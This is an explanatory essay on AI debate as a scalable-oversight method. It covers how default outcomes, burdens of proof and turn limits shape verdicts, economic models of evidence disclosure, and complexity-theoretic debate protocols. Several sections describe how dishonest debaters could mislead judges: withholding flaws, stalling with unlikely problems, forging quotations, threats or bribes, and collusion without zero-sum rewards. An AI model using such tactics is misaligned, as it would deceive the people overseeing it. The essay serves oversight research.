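# Do AI debate and judging reach true answers without a default outcome?

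## What counts as settling a question, and what is a default?

In AI debate, two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI system, reads the arguments and gives a verdict. It is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not reliably check alone. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent makes many small decisions, each with several plausible options, and its instructions leave out some of the rules it should follow, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished paper and code very hard to evaluate directly.

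A debate nearly always returns an answer. That answer may come from the arguments or from a rule for when the arguments don't decide the question, and the two cases can look identical from the outside.

### The basic debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for example under the instruction to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and neither is rewarded for honesty itself. The proposal therefore relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who lies should expect to be exposed, and honesty becomes the better way to win. Irving and colleagues treat whether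 the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes a small version of debate with human debaters, which shows how a judge might reach an answer they couldn't reach alone. The two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. One debater tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. Both may draw rectangles and say what is inside them, and at the end each may reveal one pixel. A single pixel is almost no evidence of whether a photograph shows a cat. But if the liar describes a dog's floppy ear as a cat's pointed one, the honest debater can ask what should then be visible beside it, and the two can keep narrowing their disagreement until it concerns a patch so small that one pixel exposes the lie.

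The pixel can settle the question because it is the only part of the debate that cannot be false. Irving and colleagues contrast this with a coin flip. If nobody ever reveals the coin, debating whether it landed heads is useless. A judge who must name a winner in that debate will still name one.

To find out what the second debater adds, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about short stories that the judges had not read. The consultant had an even chance of defending the correct answer, and got twice the space of a single debater so that judges could read as much argument per round as in debate. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a system can learn to sound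 right to raters who can't tell whether it is right.

### Verdict, agreement and truth

The verdict is the answer the procedure returns. The parties agree when they hold the same answer. Whether an answer is true doesn't depend on the verdict or on agreement.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give useful names to three ways a discussion between two AI advisers can end. The advisers begin with different answers, one of them correct, and may change their minds as they talk. If both finish on the correct answer, the result is a "truth-consensus". If both finish on the wrong one, it is an "agreement trap". If they still disagree when the turns run out, it is "disagreement collapse". A judge then gives a verdict in every case, so a verdict can be right even if the advisers never agreed, or wrong even if they did.

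In standard debate, as Jiang and colleagues define it, each side defends its initial answer throughout, so every debate ends in disagreement at the turn limit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also prevents agreement by forbidding debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement. A verdict under such rules is evidence about what persuaded the judge, but not about whether either debater changed its mind.

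Some designs let a debater concede, but what the concession means varies. In the game of Irving and colleagues, a debater resigns on concluding that no further statement would change the judge's mind. This is a prediction about the judge, and it could be correct even when the resigning debater has the true answer. In *Writeup*, a set of debate rules developed at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so the judge can treat as true anything both debaters accept. That assumption may be wrong. Barnes and colleagues reply that what the judge does when both debaters lie does not change the best way of playing, but they leave open how the assumption would affect the training of real systems.

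A debate can also produce a verdict that nobody is convinced of. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), AI agents discuss a moral question for at most four rounds and stop early if they agree. Each agent must return one of five labels. An unsure agent may say so in its explanation, but the label doesn't record its uncertainty.

### Where a default enters

The default outcome is the verdict a procedure returns when the parties do not settle the question. Any procedure that must always answer yes or no has one, even if its designers never wrote it down. It can take effect when nobody objects, when the judges split, when a side fails to meet its burden of proof, or when time runs out.

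Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge assumes that a debater's argument is correct if the other debater cannot exhibit a flaw in it. An opponent who knows that a flaw exists but cannot say where it is therefore loses, just as one facing a sound argument would. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the theory of the game, points out a similar convention in the formal proofs about debate, where the judge takes claims about large computations as true until a debater shows otherwise.

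Courts have long needed a rule for evenly split judges. In *Oklahoma Statewide Charter School Board v. Drummond* (2025), one justice took no part and the others divided equally, so the US Supreme Court affirmed the judgment below in a single sentence. That left in place an Oklahoma decision against a Catholic charter school. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court deadlocked on Oklahoma Catholic charter school funding case* explained that the tie set no precedent, and the question could come back to the justices. If the Oklahoma court had ruled for the school, the same split would have affirmed that ruling instead.

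Panels of AI judges need similar rules, and the order in which the rules apply can change the verdict. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three AI agents decide whether a body of evidence supports a claim, and one of them is a sceptic with a veto. A fixed program combines their votes and applies the majority rule before the veto, so the sceptic cannot block a claim that the other two accept. If the program applied the veto first, the same votes could lead the panel to reject the claim.

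A burden of proof determines which side loses if the case is not made. Writing for the US Supreme Court in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*, O'Connor (1994) defined the relevant kind, the burden of persuasion, as requiring the party that bears it to lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under its "true doubt" rule, the Department of Labor had instead let the claimant win in certain disability cases when the evidence was balanced. Andrew Ondecko, who had worked as a coal miner for 31 years, claimed benefits for black lung disease. The administrative judge found each side's evidence equally probative and decided in Ondecko's favour under that rule. The Supreme Court held that the law puts the burden on the claimant. This reversed the outcome for evenly balanced cases without adding any evidence about whether the miner was ill.

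AI judges also receive instructions of this kind. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge of a visual puzzle may mark a proposed solution wrong after verifying a single mismatch. To mark it right, the judge must work out the puzzle's rule independently and check the solution against it, because a plausible story is not enough. A judge that cannot do this will reject correct solutions as well as incorrect ones.

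Time limits work in several ways. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, the debaters pick a disputed objection and hold a new round about it, then do the same within that round, until they reach a maximum depth. The judge then decides on whatever is there. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) includes a protocol that asks for unanimity and turns to a majority rule if the agents have not reached it by the end. Michael and colleagues instead let the judge choose when to stop, at a price. Their judge gives a probability for each answer and receives the score

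log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability placed on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with even odds scores −1, and one who stops at once with 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15. Another round is worth having only if the judge expects it to improve the first term by more than 0.05. This scoring has the further merit that an undecided judge can report 50%. The default enters later, when somebody has to turn that 50% into a yes or a no.

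Using a default can still be reasonable. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that when people disagree about a possibly catastrophic decision, inaction is usually a safe fallback, though it concedes that a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve one way or the other. The harm a wrong decision could do may be an excellent reason for choosing a default, but it is not evidence about which answer is true.

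### One hundred claims

Suppose a judge must accept or reject 100 claims, of which 70 are false and 30 are true. A judge who rejects everything is right 70 times without hearing an argument. If the judge instead accepts everything, the score drops to 30, although the judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones hasn't changed. A judge who listens to the arguments, accepts 24 of the true claims and rejects 49 of the false ones is right 73 times.

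| Judge | True claims accepted (of 30) | False claims rejected (of 70) | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Accepts everything | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Listens to the arguments | 24 (80%) | 49 (70%) | 73 |

Listening raised total accuracy by three points, but only the listening judge does better than chance on both true and false claims. A report on any judging procedure should therefore give accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false claims separately. Where a single number is necessary, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is calculated from all four counts (true claims accepted and rejected, false claims accepted and rejected) and equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. The listening judge scores about 0.46,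 and the two judges who never listen score 0, by the usual convention for constant answers.

Real judges tend to fall in between, persuaded about some claims and undecided about the rest. Suppose the arguments settle 40 of the 100 claims, 36 of them correctly, and that 45 of the 60 open claims are false and 15 are true. The procedure is right 36 + 45 = 81 times if open claims count as rejected, but only 36 + 15 = 51 times if they count as accepted. The debates are the same in both cases, so the 30-point difference comes entirely from the default. This suggests testing any verdict by checking whether it would stay the same if the default were reversed. In this example, only the 40 settled verdicts pass.

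The test has to compare verdicts claim by claim, because totals can hide the changes. If half of the 60 open claims had been true and half false, the procedure would have been right 66 times under either default, even though 60 verdicts would have flipped. Many experiments, including the one by Michael and colleagues, use balanced questions. Balance prevents a judge who always gives the same answer from scoring well, but it does not show how many verdicts depend on a default.

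A verdict can pass the test and still be false. Four of the 40 settled claims went the wrong way because a bad argument persuaded the judge, and those verdicts, like the others, stay the same when the default is reversed. So does the verdict of a judge who already knew the answer and ignored the debate. For the purposes of oversight, debate converges on the truth only if the verdict is correct because of the arguments and stays the same under the opposite default. Michael and colleagues ask their judges for a probability before the debaters write anything, so they can see whether the arguments changed it. Correctness is harder to check because it requires questions whose answers the experimenters already know, whereas debate is ultimately meant for questions with no other source of truth.

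Defaults matter more once verdicts become training rewards. In the set-up of Kenton and colleagues, one debater solves a mathematics problem, another argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker AI judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This training strengthens whatever earned the reward, and a win by default earns as much as a win by argument. A solver can therefore gain from work that is merely hard to fault if unchallenged solutions are accepted, and a critic can gain from spreading doubt if doubtful solutions are rejected. The judge's accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judging, because more answers are true as the solver improves. A judge who accepts everything will be right 30 times in 100 when the solver gets 30 problems right, and 70 times when the solver gets 70 right.

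The default can change what debaters tell the judge. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes an example from the researcher Vojtech Kovarik, in which a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but does better to keep quiet if confusion makes both sides lose.

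## Does competition between advocates bring out the truth by itself?

What a debater leaves out depends on what the judge infers from omissions. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers, lobbyists and litigants. Their simplest models let an advocate withhold evidence but not forge it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) states the rule that a message may list several possibilities, but the truth must be among them. A seller whose machine is grade 2 may say it is "grade 2 or better", but not "grade 3 or better".

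### What silence tells the judge

Suppose a judge has to estimate the grade of that machine, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The seller knows the grade, can prove it with a certificate, and wants the judge's estimate to be as high as possible. A judge who draws no inference from silence will estimate the grade of an uncertified machine at the average, 2.5. Sellers of grades 3 and 4 will then show their certificates, while sellers of grades 1 and 2 will withhold theirs and get estimates above their machines' true grades.

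A judge who thinks about the seller's motives realizes that only sellers of grade 1 and 2 machines withhold the certificate, and lowers the estimate for uncertified machines to 1.5. The seller of a grade 2 machine now does better by showing the certificate. That leaves only grade 1 uncertified, so the judge estimates any uncertified machine at 1, and every estimate is correct. Economists call this reasoning "unravelling".

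The judge reaches the truth by assuming the worst about whatever the seller withholds. This assumption is a default, though an unusually good one, because here it is also true. But it requires a lot of the judge. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. A judge who doesn't know that certificates exist can't infer the worst when a seller doesn't show one.

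The outcome changes if the buyer, who wants a low estimate, also has a copy of the certificate, even if the judge is as trusting as before. If the judge's estimate is below the true grade, the seller gains by showing the certificate, and if it is above, the buyer does. Neither has a reason to show it once the estimate equals the true grade. The judge ends there whether the starting estimate is 1, 2.5 or 4, so reversing the default doesn't change the result. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. Adding a second seller instead of the buyer would not help, because both sellers would want a high estimate and the trusting judge would stay at 2.5.

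The argument holds only if, for every possible mistake, someone gains from correcting it. That party must also have proof that it can easily show and that nobody can forge, and the judge must be able to understand the proof.

Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, point out that unravelling fails once a party may lack the evidence. In the example of the lone seller, if half of all sellers have lost their certificates and the judge can't tell loss from concealment, the seller is silent in six of eight equally likely cases: all four grades when the certificate is lost, and grades 1 and 2 when the seller is hiding it. The average grade in those six cases is about 2.17. A seller with proof of grade 2 would lower the judge's estimate by showing it, and so keeps hiding it. The judge's estimate for silent sellers is right on average but wrong for every machine. Assuming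 the worst would be no better, since a grade 4 machine with a lost certificate would count as grade 1. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studied an arbitrator between two disputing parties, a setting where the unravelling argument also fails.

### Using the burden of proof to draw out evidence

When a party's silence is ambiguous, a judge can still ask which party could have provided evidence. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) distinguishes the burden of persuasion, which O'Connor defined for evenly balanced cases, from the burden of production, which requires a party to provide evidence to establish a claim. Demougin and Fluet show how a court might assign the burden of production in a negligence suit. Both litigants have a basic file on the accident, and each may also have a second file with further evidence.

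In their numerical example, one kind of basic file is 0.90 times as likely if the defendant was careless as if the defendant was careful. If both sides are equally likely to have the second file, the plaintiff must produce it or lose. But if the defendant has access to it 80% of the time and the plaintiff 60%, its absence suggests that the defendant may be hiding it. The ratio for the same basic file then rises to 1.15, and a silent defendant should lose. If the access figures are swapped, the ratio falls to 0.65.

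Demougin and Fluet designed their rule to encourage people to take care, not to get the most verdicts right, but their analysis still bears on any test that reverses a default. Defendants will pay to produce further evidence if they expect to lose without it, but not if they expect to win. Two courts with the same standard of proof can therefore settle into different ways of ruling, each of which makes sense given how the litigants behave. Reversing the default can thus change what the parties say as well as how the judge scores it, so a fair test has to run the dispute again under the new rule rather than rescore the old transcripts. Demougin and Fluet also find that a more active court can avoid settling into the bad way of ruling by announcing during the proceedings how it will rule if nobody adds anything.

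### Two arguments about five facts

So far the judge has had time to see all the evidence. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a judge who has too little time. The judge must choose between two outcomes based on five facts, called aspects. Each aspect favours one debater's outcome, and the right outcome is the one that most aspects favour. The debaters know all five aspects and can't lie, and in the main model they can raise only aspects that favour their own side. The judge has time for only two arguments. With time for three, the judge would need to hear only one debater, since a debater who can show three favourable aspects should win.

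There are 32 possible patterns of aspects, and Glazer and Rubinstein count the patterns in which each procedure gives the wrong verdict.

| Procedure | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One speaker, who wins by showing any two aspects | 10 |
| One speaker, best possible rule | 4 |
| Two debaters speaking at the same time, best possible rule | 5 |
| Two debaters speaking in turn, best possible rule | 3 |

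The best rule for a single speaker accepts two aspects only if both come from aspects 1, 2 and 3 or both from aspects 4 and 5. Any speaker with a true majority can do this, and a speaker with only two favourable aspects often can't. Adding an opponent who speaks at the same time makes things worse, because neither debater can respond to the other. Under Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule for this case, each debater has to guess what the other will say in ten of the 32 patterns, and the verdict in those patterns is effectively a coin flip, which accounts for the five expected errors.

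Having debaters speak in turn helps because the judge can learn from an opponent's failure to answer. Under the best rule, the first debater raises one aspect of the issue, and the second wins only by giving particular replies.

| Opener raises aspect | Responder wins by showing aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If the opener raises aspect 2 and the responder can show neither 3 nor 5, the judge learns that all three aspects favour the opener, which is a majority. Establishing this takes at most two arguments. Aspects 1 and 3 each have only one permitted reply, so an opener who raises one of them can win with two favourable aspects. This produces two of the three errors. The third occurs when aspects 1, 3 and 5 favour the opener. The responder can then answer whatever the opener says, so the opener loses despite having the majority.

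Under this rule, aspect 3 is a winning reply to aspect 2 but not to aspect 1, although every aspect carries equal weight. This is because the judge also learns from what the responder leaves out. Suppose the opener raises 1 and the responder answers with 3. A responder who had aspect 2 would have used it, so the judge can infer that 2 favours the opener. The opener then has two aspects and the responder has one. With 4 and 5 unknown, the opener has the majority with probability 0.75. If the responder had answered with 2, that probability would have been only 0.2.

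People may already reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students in Tel Aviv how best to answer evidence that education had declined in Bangkok. Half chose evidence of improvement in Manila over equally good evidence from Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Skipping the nearest city may sound like admitting that education declined there too. But a simple rule based on region performs badly. If the judge requires a Far Eastern city to answer a Far Eastern one, and a city from elsewhere to answer one from elsewhere, the debate gives seven wrong verdicts. Hearing a single speaker, who must show two cities from the same group, gives only four. The benefit of having an opponent therefore depends on the judge knowing a rule that few people would think of.

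Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate with no errors. The opener lists three aspects as favourable and wins unless the responder shows that one of them isn't. The opener can make a true list exactly when a majority of the aspects are favourable. If the debaters swap roles, the default favours the other side, but all 32 verdicts stay the same. The default is harmless here because the responder can always refute a false item. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, reach a similar but more general result. They show that a judge who knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict can reach full and correct conclusions even when the speakers can prove surprisingly little.

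### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, carry this kind of analysis over to AI. In their "feature debate", a world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and a question asks for the value of some function *f* of those features. Both debaters see the whole world. Each states an answer between 0 and 1, and they then take turns revealing one feature at a time for *N* rounds, which makes 2*N* arguments. The judge knows how likely each world was at the start and updates correctly on each revealed feature, but ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to reveal. If the judge's final estimate is *e*, the debater who answered *a*₁ against an opponent's *a*₂ receives

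|*e* − *a*₂| − |*e* − *a*₁|,

and the opponent receives the negative of this. A debater thus wins by being closer to where the judge ends up. The procedure returns the winner's answer, or picks at random after a tie. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if it returns the true answer whenever both debaters play optimally.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate is truth-promoting. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features whatever the opponent does, so the judge reaches the truth regardless of starting beliefs, and neither debater gains by giving a different answer. One more relevant feature removes this guarantee. The error can then be as large as 1, and for some questions it averages one half.

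Competition can fail when one side of a question is harder to argue. Suppose the claim is that five features all equal 1, each was 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the debate lasts two rounds. If the claim is false, a debater can refute it by revealing a single 0. If it is true, the honest debater can reveal only two of the five features, while the opponent reveals irrelevant ones. Three remain unknown, so the judge gives the claim a probability of ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. Both debaters can foresee this, so both answer 1/8 when the correct answer is 1.

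The judge's starting belief fills the gap, acting here as a default. If the judge had thought each feature 90% likely to be 1, the same facts and arguments would have led to a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

On other questions, the judge stays undecided or keeps reversing its estimate until the end. Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. If the judge considers each feature equally likely to be 0 or 1, its estimate stays at one half until a debater reveals the last relevant feature, so a debater who benefits from confusion only needs to withhold one. If the judge instead expects most features to be 0, each revealed 1 reverses its confident estimate, which gives whoever speaks last a large advantage.

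A dishonest debater can stall when a question includes unlikely problems with equally unlikely fixes. For instance, an accountant might find a payment without a receipt when the receipt is in another folder. Before anyone mentions the problem or the fix, the two cancel out in the judge's estimate. Once the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate falls sharply, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fix. Kovařík and Carey show that a question can contain many such pairs, or problems that take several turns to explain away, so that the honest debater runs out of time before reaching the main point.

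A short debate can mislead the judge even when arguments are independent pieces of evidence that add up. Kovařík and Carey measure each argument by how far it moves the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, ten arguments for a claim are worth 1 each, and three against it are worth 2 each. All the evidence adds up to 10 − 6 = 4, a probability of about 98%. After three rounds, the judge has heard three arguments from each side, which add up to 3 − 6 = −3, or about 5%. The true side takes the lead only in the seventh round.

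Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the speaking order significantly changes the debaters' payoffs, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. This test would detect the swinging judge but not the failure in the five-feature claim, where either order leads to 1/8. Changing the judge's starting belief does reveal that failure.

### AI debaters can forge evidence and keep talking

Some of these assumptions fit AI debaters fairly well. The basic debate game is zero-sum, whereas human advocates may share interests. Kovařík and Carey warn that without zero-sum rewards, debaters could benefit by not exposing each other. Two copies of the same model will probably also have similar knowledge, but they may share blind spots, in which case silence shows only that neither noticed the flaw.

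Forgery is a bigger difficulty. If the seller and the buyer can both print perfect certificates of any grade, the judge will see a 4 from the seller and a 1 from the buyer whatever the machine is like, and will again estimate 2.5.

Economists have also studied the case in between, in which senders can lie but larger lies hurt the liar more. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, models two opposed and fully informed senders and finds some misreporting in every equilibrium (a stable combination of strategies). In some equilibria the judge still always learns the truth, but only by interpreting unexpected reports in implausible ways. In the plausible equilibria, both senders tell the truth when the facts are clear-cut and sometimes lie when the facts are nearly balanced. Vaccari also shows that a procedure in which the judge investigates can then be better than an adversarial one, whereas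 the reverse holds when evidence is fully verifiable.

How much advocates lose by lying even determines whether a second advocate is worth having. Suppose a claim deserves acceptance if its true score is at least 0, and its advocate gains 3 if it is accepted but loses 1 for each point of exaggeration. A sceptical judge can accept only reports of 3 or more. Advocates of false claims would then lose more than they gained by exaggerating enough to be accepted. Advocates of true claims would not, though many would still have to exaggerate. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, show that a sufficiently sceptical judge can do better with one biased source than with two opposed ones, but they argue that this is not the outcome to expect from a single source. Compared with the single-source outcome they consider reasonable, adding an opposed source helps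 the judge if that source loses enough by lying. How the judge consults the two may also matter. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that hearing opposed agents publicly and in turn is the only minimal arrangement that is both efficient and robust to collusion.

An AI debater has no career to lose, so only the protocol can penalise it for lying. Suppose an invented quotation raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 70% if it goes unnoticed, and loses the debate if the judge catches it. Inventing quotations then raises the debater's overall chance of winning unless the judge catches at least two in seven of them. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their analysis on the grounds that the opponent can point to the lie and the judge can then test and penalise it. One check per debate may be enough, as when the judge checks a single pixel of the photograph. A check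 doesn't help when a debater cites the result of an experiment that the judge can't repeat, or when the opponent doesn't know that the quotation is false.

Debates still need to be short even when debaters can argue at any length, because the limit in both models is how much the judge can take in. A debater that produces objections without effort can use up the judge's time more easily than a human could. Kovařík and Carey add that debaters might manipulate the judge in ways their model leaves out, including threats and bribes, which only need to be believable to work. Finding out which rhetorical tricks work on human judges requires experiments.

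Their most promising remedy is to let debaters make high-level claims that commit them to details, as the list of three aspects does. Refuting one detail then refutes the whole claim, so the judge doesn't need to hear the rest. Complexity theorists have worked out the limits of this approach.

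## When does the honest side win, and who wins if nobody objects?

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, which is complexity theory's rough definition of feasible. The number of steps such a program takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. They show that, if both debaters play as well as possible, this judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

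### Following a lie down to one number

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The correct count is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes. Alice must split each disputed range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then chooses which half to dispute.

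| Disputed range | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the lie in a different half, but at least one half had to be false because the halves must add up to her false total. If Alice had claimed six and kept telling the truth, Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement about a single number. Doubling the range adds only one split. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰ of them), the debate takes 100 splits, and the judge still tests only one number.

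The general proof has the same structure. Alice should win if she has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. In symbols,

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …),

where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", *q* is the question, the *x*'s are the statements, and *H* is the judge's verdict. If Alice makes one statement and Bob none, the formula covers the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a judge can check directly. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, it covers all of PSPACE.

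Ordinary arguments can take this form too. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the expedited service.

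Some debates will run out of turns before reaching a statement the judge can check. Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater win by showing that this will happen. For example, Alice might claim that a game won't be resolved within 100 moves, and then play to delay the result. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise, she has justified her claim of ignorance. This gives the judge a third possible verdict instead of a default.

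The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that the reward is zero-sum. The prime-counting debate can fail if any of these assumptions is false. Bob must know the true count for every range he might dispute, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) steps for numbers below 2¹⁰⁰. If he chose halves at random, he would catch Alice once in 16 debates about the numbers up to 15, and practically never in a debate with 100 splits. A judge who thought 15 was prime would rule for Alice even if Bob had made all four choices correctly. And if Bob were also rewarded for the wrong answer, he could dispute a half that Alice had counted correctly, and the judge would find no error.

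Irving and colleagues tested strong play in a much simpler setting, using images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. One debater then argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing the six pixels the judge saw. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar did not have to.

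The order of play also mattered more when the liar hadn't named a digit. In those debates, the honest debater won 67.4% of the time when moving first and 81.5% when moving second, compared with 87.4% and 90.4% when the liar had named one. Play in all these debates was as close to ideal as it usually gets in experiments, because neither debater could falsify a pixel and both could use the judge itself to search through thousands of continuations.

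### Objecting to one step of a long task

Real AI systems have limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. In exchange, the rules cover fewer questions, because a person with enough patience must be able to check the whole task by reading a written record of every step.

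In one example, an AI system called Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Its plan includes leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Deciding whether a study has such a flaw takes human judgment, and a long review involves many such decisions. The aim is to ask people about only one of them.

If people always gave the same answer to the same question, this would be fairly easy. Alice would write down every step, Bob would point to one he considered wrong, and the judge would check only that step. But people disagree, so Alice has to report probabilities, and this gives her a new way to cheat. Irving and colleagues had noticed that a dishonest debater could choose the outcomes of chance events so that each looked plausible but the whole sequence was extremely unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having both debaters contribute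 to the randomness. At each step:

1. Alice reports the probability *p* that the answer is yes, given the earlier steps.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop the whole-number part. If either number is truly random, so is the result, and the other debater can't steer it.
3. Alice records "yes" if the result is at most *p*, and "no" otherwise.
4. Bob lets the step stand, or objects and ends the debate.

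The random numbers come from separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate with each other. Questioning separate copies in this way is called cross-examination.

If Bob objects, the judge collects *r* human judgments on the disputed step and compares the share of yes answers with *p*. Bob wins if the two differ by at least the tolerance, and otherwise Alice wins. The formulas are

*r* = 192*d*² ln 100 and tolerance = 1/(4*d*), with *d* = 150*K* rounded up,

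where ln is the natural logarithm. *K*, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much the final answer can depend on small changes in human opinion. If the probability of a yes changes by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability of a final yes changes by at most about *K* points. A task that comes down to a single human judgment has a *K* of 1.

For *K* = 1, *d* is 150. Settling one objection therefore takes 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million, human judgments, and the tolerance is 1/600. If Alice reports that 75% of people would call a study flawed, she wins only if the measured share is between about 74.8% and 75.2%. At one minute per judgment, settling the objection would take about 166 years of full-time work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the number of judgments constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the task. They chose convenient constants rather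 than the smallest possible ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, would still require about 3.3 million judgments for the same reliability.

The number of judgments per objection rises quickly with *K*. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 100 of its clauses are. If each clause passes with probability 0.999 rather than 1, the probability that the whole contract passes falls to about 0.905, so *K* is about 100. One objection then takes about 199 billion judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their protocol saves effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

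If the claim is true, an honest Alice provably wins at least 60% of the time, whatever Bob does. If it is false, Alice wins at most 40% of the time against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result is enough to make the verdict 99% reliable.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate use human judgments to define what is "true". If 75% of people wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, Alice must report 75% to be safe from an objection. Asking more people reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. The paper's own guarantees instead include a limit on how often the human carries out a check incorrectly. Experiments can measure how often real judges err.

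### If Bob never objects

If Bob lets every step stand, the verdict is the last answer Alice recorded. If she reports honest probabilities for a false claim, that answer will usually be "no", so the rule doesn't automatically favour her. But unless Bob objects, a dishonest Alice can guarantee a "yes" by reporting a probability of 1 at the last step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on this default even more after training. People judge the disputed steps only during training. Once the system is in use, users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

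The default is harmless if Bob can find misreported steps and gains from doing so. An honest Bob estimates the probability at every step himself and objects if his estimate differs from Alice's by at least 1/(2*d*), or 1/300 when *K* is 1. The judge upholds a justified objection at least 98% of the time, and rejects an objection to an accurate report just as reliably. Bob's silence is then good evidence that Alice reported honestly. The same reasoning applies to the hidden photograph of a cat or a dog, where a debater who could expose a false claim by revealing one pixel, but doesn't, in effect admits that the claim is true.

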